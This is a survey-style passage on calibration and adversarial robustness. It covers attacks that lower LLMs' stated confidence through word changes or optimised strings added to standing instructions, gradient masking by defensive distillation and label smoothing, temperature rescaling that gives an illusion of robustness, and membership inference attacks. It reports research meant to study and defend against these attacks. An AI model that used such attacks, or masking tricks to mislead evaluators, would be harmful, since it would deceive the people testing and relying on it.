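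To lower the worst case, Emde and colleagues continued training robust networks on examples chosen to harm calibration by raising either the Brier score or the ECE. The table shows the estimated worst-case ECE on CIFAR-10 for networks with similar certified accuracy (the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every change within the radius).

| Radius | Certified accuracy, % | Adversarial training | Brier version | ECE version |
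|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86 | 0.109 | 0.100 | 0.101 |
| 0.20 | 74–78 | 0.278 | 0.271 | 0.272 |
| 0.50 | 56–59 | 0.493 | 0.413 | 0.422 |
| 1.00 | 35–38 | 0.564 | 0.521 | 0.471 |

The gains are clear only at the two larger radii, where even the improved worst case is above 0.4. Gains on three other datasets are consistent, but on ImageNet they are only one or two percentage points.

### Confidence that a language model states in words

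In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) attacked the percentages that language models give when asked how sure they are. An attacker doesn't need access to the model's probabilities, because the percentage is in the reply. Most of their tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with 200 questions from each of three datasets.

One attack replaced, swapped or deleted words in the question. It succeeded on 42% of questions, lowering stated confidence by an average of 18 percentage points on those and 7.6 points across all questions. In smaller tests on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, the average drop was about 5 points. Another attack added an optimised string of words to the model's standing instructions. It lowered Llama-3-8B's confidence by 10 points on average and by almost 30 in the worst case, but lowered GPT-3.5's by less than 2.

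These attacks often changed the answers as well, so they were not pure calibration attacks. The word-changing attack altered 42% of the right answers and 74% of the wrong ones. Obadinma and Zhu tried only to lower confidence. Raising it in wrong answers could do more harm, but the models were usually so confident already that there was little room to raise it further.

A small drop in stated confidence isn't necessarily a good sign. When Obadinma and Zhu deleted a question's words one by one, the answers changed more and more often, as they should, but average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original level even with most of the question gone. Confidence was therefore stable partly because it depended too little on the question.

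Defences worked poorly. Paraphrasing the prompt, or randomly altering it several times, removed little of the attack's effect and changed the stated confidence even when there was no attack. Filters for suspicious text missed most of the prompts the attacker had altered.

Ordinary rewording does less damage. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found stated confidence fairly stable when the wording of the prompt changed, though less so in models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. *JevAdvBench* (2026) reports that an attacker who added distractor sentences or substituted synonyms barely affected Jev, a model trained to make calibrated decisions. The benchmark therefore tests a stronger attacker, who writes the description of the situation Jev must judge. It checks whether declining uncertain cases still works under that attack.

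## Does a less confident network resist attack better?

Networks trained to resist attack tend to be less confident than ordinary ones, but making a network less confident doesn't make it more resistant. Several defences based on softer labels or rescaled probabilities only made adversarial examples harder to find, and better attacks then found them. Lower confidence can help or hurt against attackers who want to learn what was in the training data rather than cause errors, depending on whether it narrows the difference between the network's outputs on training examples and on new ones.

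### Adversarial training

Ordinary training lowers the loss on each example as it stands. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of it that an attacker could make:

min over θ of the average of [max over x̃ of L(x̃, y, θ)]

where θ stands for the network's weights, y is the label, and x̃ can be any allowed alteration of the input x. In practice, each training step first attacks the network and then updates the weights on the altered examples. The usual attack for images is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps, and moves the input back whenever a step leaves the allowed range.

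Training a model to resist attacks is harder with text, because a word cannot be changed by a tiny amount and searching for harmful replacements at every training step would take too long. Many methods therefore alter the numerical vectors that represent the words. The simplest and most common method attacks an ordinary model once and adds the resulting texts to the training data.

### Are robust networks less confident?

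*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained image networks from a public leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same designs. In one typical pair, the ordinary network classified 95.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but none under a standard set of attacks. The adversarially trained one classified 89.7% of the unaltered images correctly, and 59.5% under attack.

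In this paper, overconfidence means the average confidence in wrong answers, not the gap between confidence and accuracy. By that measure, the robust networks were consistently less overconfident, with or without an attack, but they were not always better calibrated on unaltered images. The paper gives an average ECE of 0.67 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. That can't be the usual ECE, since an overconfident network that is 95% accurate can't have an ECE above 0.05.

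Lower confidence didn't make errors easier to detect on unaltered images. For two designs, the AUROC was 90% and 93% with ordinary training, and 85% and 88% with standard adversarial training. Under PGD, the ordinary networks fell to 9% and 28%, far below chance, because they were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Both robust networks reached 96%. But errors caused by a black-box attack were, on average, little easier to detect in robust networks than in ordinary ones. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that the robust networks had overfitted to the gradient-based attacks used in training.

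The comparison can't show that adversarial training alone lowered confidence, because some robust networks were also trained on more data than their ordinary counterparts. Architecture mattered too, since two designs had unusually low confidence whether or not they were trained adversarially.

Adversarial training could plausibly make a network less confident. Ordinary training keeps rewarding larger logits even after a network fits nearly all its examples. An adversarially trained network probably keeps misclassifying many of the altered examples, and larger logits would raise the loss on those. If so, adversarial training causes the lower confidence, and there is no reason to expect that lowering confidence would make a network more robust.

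### Inputs that are easy to attack

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, looked for a link between calibration and robustness within ordinary networks. For each test image, they found the smallest change that altered the network's answer, then sorted the images into ten equal groups by the size of that change.

On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, accuracy and confidence were both lower for images that were easier to attack, but confidence exceeded accuracy in every group. ECE was generally highest among the easily attacked images and close to zero among the most robust ones. ImageNet was a partial exception, because its most easily attacked group was fairly well calibrated.

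Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because a network can be only slightly overconfident on images it nearly always gets right. Easily attacked images lie near a boundary between classes, where errors are more common. The correlation therefore doesn't show that vulnerability to attack causes miscalibration.

It can still guide training. Qin and colleagues gave each of ten groups of training images its own amount of label smoothing. After every pass through the data, they changed the target probability of the correct class in each group by

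−α (confidence − accuracy)

where α is a step size, and confidence and accuracy come from validation images that are about equally easy to attack. Groups in which the network is overconfident thus get softer labels. Sorting the training images by confidence wouldn't have worked, because the network is almost 100% confident on nearly all of them.

The table gives the ECE.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet, corrupted |
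|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.025 | 0.061 | 0.167 | 0.107 |
| Label smoothing | 0.011 | 0.028 | 0.101 | 0.081 |
| One adaptive amount of smoothing | 0.012 | 0.027 | 0.096 | 0.080 |
| Separate amounts for ten groups | 0.006 | 0.023 | 0.064 | 0.069 |

Most of the benefit over ordinary label smoothing came from the grouping rather than from adapting the amount of smoothing. Temperature scaling reached 0.008 on CIFAR-10 and 0.043 on CIFAR-100, although other researchers have used it to get well below 0.02 on CIFAR-100. Averaging five ordinary networks did about as well as the new method on corrupted CIFAR-10 images (0.065) and better on corrupted ImageNet images (0.042). Qin and colleagues present their method as a way to improve calibration and don't claim that it makes networks harder to attack.

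### Softer labels as a defence

Some researchers have claimed that training on softer labels makes a network more resistant to attack. An early example is defensive distillation, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015. It trains one network at a high temperature, then trains a second network at the same temperature to copy the first one's probabilities. The second network then runs at a temperature of 1.

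Despite its soft labels, this network is extremely confident. Training divided its logits by a large number, so it learned large logits to compensate. At a temperature of 1, these logits give confidences close to 100%. The gradients that early attacks relied on nearly vanish, so those attacks failed. In 2016, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated the defence with attacks that used the logits instead of the probabilities. Researchers call this false protection gradient masking. Adversarial examples still exist, but the gradients are too small to help an attacker find them.

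Label smoothing went through a similar cycle. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert, 2019) reported that it improved resistance to several common attacks without slowing training. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) then tested it against stronger attacks.

The smoothing share was 0.9, which gave the highest accuracy under PGD. On CIFAR-10, this sets a target of 0.19 for the correct class and 0.09 for each of the others. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The table gives accuracy in percent.

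| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7 | 86.8 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.0 | 52.3 |
| PGD, 20 smaller steps | 74.8 | 51.2 |
| PGD aimed at one wrong class after another | 25.0 | 50.3 |
| PGD with automatic step sizes | 6.9 | 49.4 |
| PGD from many varied starting points | 0.2 | 49.1 |
| PGD examples made for an ordinary network | 8.2 | 85.2 |

Label smoothing looks better than adversarial training against ordinary PGD. But accuracy rose when PGD took more, smaller steps, which is one warning sign, because a longer search should normally lower accuracy at least as much. According to Fu and colleagues, the search was getting stuck in unhelpful directions, and using larger steps or new starting points fixed this.

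The last row is the simplest evidence of masking. Images altered to fool an ordinary network also fooled the smoothed one, so the smoothed network still had weak points. The apparent protection became substantial only with a smoothing share above 0.3, much more than the usual 0.1.

Label smoothing hasn't reliably helped adversarial training either. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) applied it to extra training images labelled by another classifier, to try to offset wrong labels. Accuracy under attack got worse, with no clear relation to the amount of smoothing.

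### How a temperature can hide adversarial examples

Label smoothing changes the network during training, so it could have produced a real gain in robustness. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) changed only the temperature of a trained text classifier, which ruled out a real gain.

The classifier is a DeBERTa language model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. It gets 89.0% of unaltered reviews right. A very low temperature raised its average confidence from 97% to 99.98%, and a very high one lowered it to just above 50%. Three of the attacks (TextFooler, PWWS and BAE) replace words, and DeepWordBug changes characters. The table gives accuracy under attack in percent. "Corrected" means the attacker first found a better temperature.

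| Attack | Original | Raised confidence | Raised, corrected | Lowered confidence | Lowered, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17.8 | 54.4 | 17.8 | 21.0 | 17.8 |
| PWWS | 20.4 | 59.3 | 20.5 | 25.2 | 20.9 |
| DeepWordBug | 20.1 | 65.6 | 21.6 | 32.2 | 22.0 |
| BAE | 31.4 | 37.7 | 31.4 | 31.2 | 31.4 |

Raising the classifier's confidence by changing its temperature tripled its accuracy under TextFooler, but it can't have made the classifier more robust. Temperature doesn't affect which class the classifier predicts, so every text that fools the original classifier also fools the altered one.

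TextFooler checks how much each change to the text lowers the probability of the correct class. Suppose the two logits differ by 4, and replacing a word narrows the gap to 3. At a temperature of 1, the confidence falls from 0.982 to 0.953, so the attacker knows that the replacement helped. At a temperature of 0.1, the gaps become 40 and 30. Both confidences are then within one part in a trillion of 1, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to exactly 1. The attacker sees no change and has to guess which replacements help. Gradient-based attacks have the same problem, because the slope of the softmax is almost zero there.

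Extreme underconfidence can hide the signal too. At a temperature of one million, the same two gaps give confidences of 0.50000100 and 0.50000075, which are only about four rounding steps apart, so the effect of a less important word could disappear. Raina and colleagues explain both cases by the very narrow range of confidences, which makes the attacker's signal noisy. With two classes, rounding is probably the main reason TextFooler loses the signal, since in exact arithmetic the temperature wouldn't change which replacement looks best.

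Underconfidence had a small effect on film reviews but a larger one on news articles sorted into four topics, where accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 32% to 59% with very low confidence and to 85% with very high confidence.

An attacker who can read the logits can remove the illusion by applying a temperature to them, searching for adversarial texts using the rescaled probabilities, and then submitting those texts to the unaltered classifier. Ordinary temperature scaling on a validation set was enough for the overconfident version, but it failed for the underconfident one, whose average confidence stayed just above 50%. Raina and colleagues succeeded there by searching instead for the temperature at which a trial attack did the most damage.

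Developers can create this illusion of robustness by accident. Some training procedures rescale every gradient to the same length, so the steps don't shrink as the loss falls. This probably let the logits keep growing, and average confidence reached about 99.96%. One adversarial training method with this feature appeared to raise accuracy under TextFooler to 56.5%, but correcting the temperature reduced it to 18.4%.

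Testing with transferred examples exposed the weakness of label smoothing, but it would not have revealed most of this illusion of robustness. The adversarially trained classifier had an accuracy of 52.5% on TextFooler examples made for the original classifier. Raina and colleagues therefore recommend including a temperature correction in every robustness test.

### Training at a high temperature

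Training at a high temperature still improved robustness after that correction. Raina and colleagues trained the film review classifier with its logits divided by 200, then corrected the temperature before attacking it. Accuracy rose from 18.8% to 26.8% under TextFooler and from 21.1% to 35.2% under DeepWordBug, while accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by one point. The high temperature also helped when combined with adversarial training, but only against attacks that the training hadn't used. For a classifier trained on DeepWordBug examples, it lowered accuracy under DeepWordBug slightly, from 37.4% to 36.4%.

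Raina and colleagues' explanation is that dividing the logits by 200 forces the network to push the logits of different classes further apart, so an attacker must shift them more to change the prediction. Larger logits can't be the whole reason, because the correction cancels any simple change of scale. The training must also have changed how the logits respond to the text, and the paper leaves a rigorous explanation to future work. The correction also rules out only one kind of masking, so another attack might still shrink the gain. The result isn't evidence that lower confidence helps, since a network trained this way is more confident than usual before the correction.

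### Was this example in the training data?

A membership inference attack is an attempt to find out whether a network was trained on a particular example. If a hospital trained a network only on patients with some disease, knowing that someone's record was in the training data would reveal their diagnosis. The simplest attack classifies an example as training data if the network's confidence on it is above a threshold. A stronger one, the likelihood ratio attack, involves training many networks, some with the example and some without, and checking which group the target network resembles more.

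Chen and Pattabiraman (2023) argue in *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* that all these attacks exploit overconfidence on training examples. On Purchase100, a set of shopping records in 100 classes, an ordinary network's average confidence was more than 25 points higher on training data than on test data. Their defence combines very soft labels with an entropy term identical to the confidence penalty. It also replaces the probabilities in every output with those from a random input, while keeping the order of the classes.

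The table gives the share of training examples that the best attack could identify while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other examples.

| Defence on Purchase100 | Test accuracy, % | Members identified, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9 | 14.4 |
| Soft labels | 81.8 | 4.8 |
| Confidence penalty | 81.1 | 3.4 |
| Soft labels and confidence penalty | 81.2 | 1.9 |
| Both, with replaced outputs | 81.2 | 0.4 |

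The confidence penalty alone removed about three quarters of the leak without reducing accuracy. But the full defence makes the confidences useless for anything else. With 100 classes, the maximum entropy is 4.61, and the defended network's outputs had an average entropy of about 4.49 on both training and test data. Once the probabilities come from random inputs, confidence no longer depends on the example, so a hospital couldn't use it to choose which scans to review.

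Ordinary label smoothing, tuned for accuracy, didn't reliably protect the data. On Texas100, a set of hospital records, it raised the share of identified members from 3.9% to 5.6%.

Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2021) concluded the opposite in *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks*, calling overconfidence a natural defence. When a network assigns nearly 100% confidence to many unfamiliar images, they look like training data, so the attacker gets many false positives. They tested this with a 50-layer ResNet on photographs of dog breeds. The last column shows the AUROC of an attack that uses only the confidence.

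| Network | Test accuracy, % | ECE | Attack AUROC, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.7 | 0.251 | 78.1 |
| Label smoothing of 0.1 | 64.7 | 0.058 | 85.6 |
| Laplace approximation | 59.6 | 0.056 | 78.2 |
| Temperature of 10 | 59.7 | 0.510 | 69.8 |
| Stronger weight decay | 48.2 | 0.119 | 61.8 |

Label smoothing greatly improved calibration and made the network less confident on new images, but it also made it easier to identify which images were in the training set. This fits Müller and colleagues' finding that smoothing clusters training images more tightly than new ones.

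The results in Hintersdorf and colleagues' table contradict the general trade-off they infer between calibration and privacy. The Laplace approximation, applied after training to account for uncertainty in the last layer's weights, reduced the ECE just as much without helping the attacker. Stronger weight decay improved both calibration and privacy but lowered accuracy by more than 11 points. A temperature of 10 gave no protection against an attack that used the three highest probabilities. Each result comes from a single training run.

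The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because the attacker needs a difference in confidence between training images and new ones. An attacker can learn little from a network with confidences of 0.99 on training images and 0.98 on new ones, however overconfident it is, but much more from one with 0.90 and 0.60. Chen and Pattabiraman's defence narrowed this gap, while label smoothing on the dog photographs widened it.

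The same distinction limits a theoretical result. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks*, a different team from the one that studied error detection, define overconfidence on an example as

Δ = (p_in − p*) / p*

where p* is the true probability of the example's label and p_in is the average probability that networks trained on the example give that label. They prove an upper bound on how much better than guessing the attacker can do. An approximate form of the bound rises with Δ and falls when the labels are more uncertain or the training data more limited. It is also higher when the attacker sees the probabilities of all classes instead of only the label's.

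However, their model assumes that networks not trained on the example give its label a probability of p* on average. Δ is then also the relative gap between members and non-members, so the theory doesn't cover a network that is equally overconfident on both.
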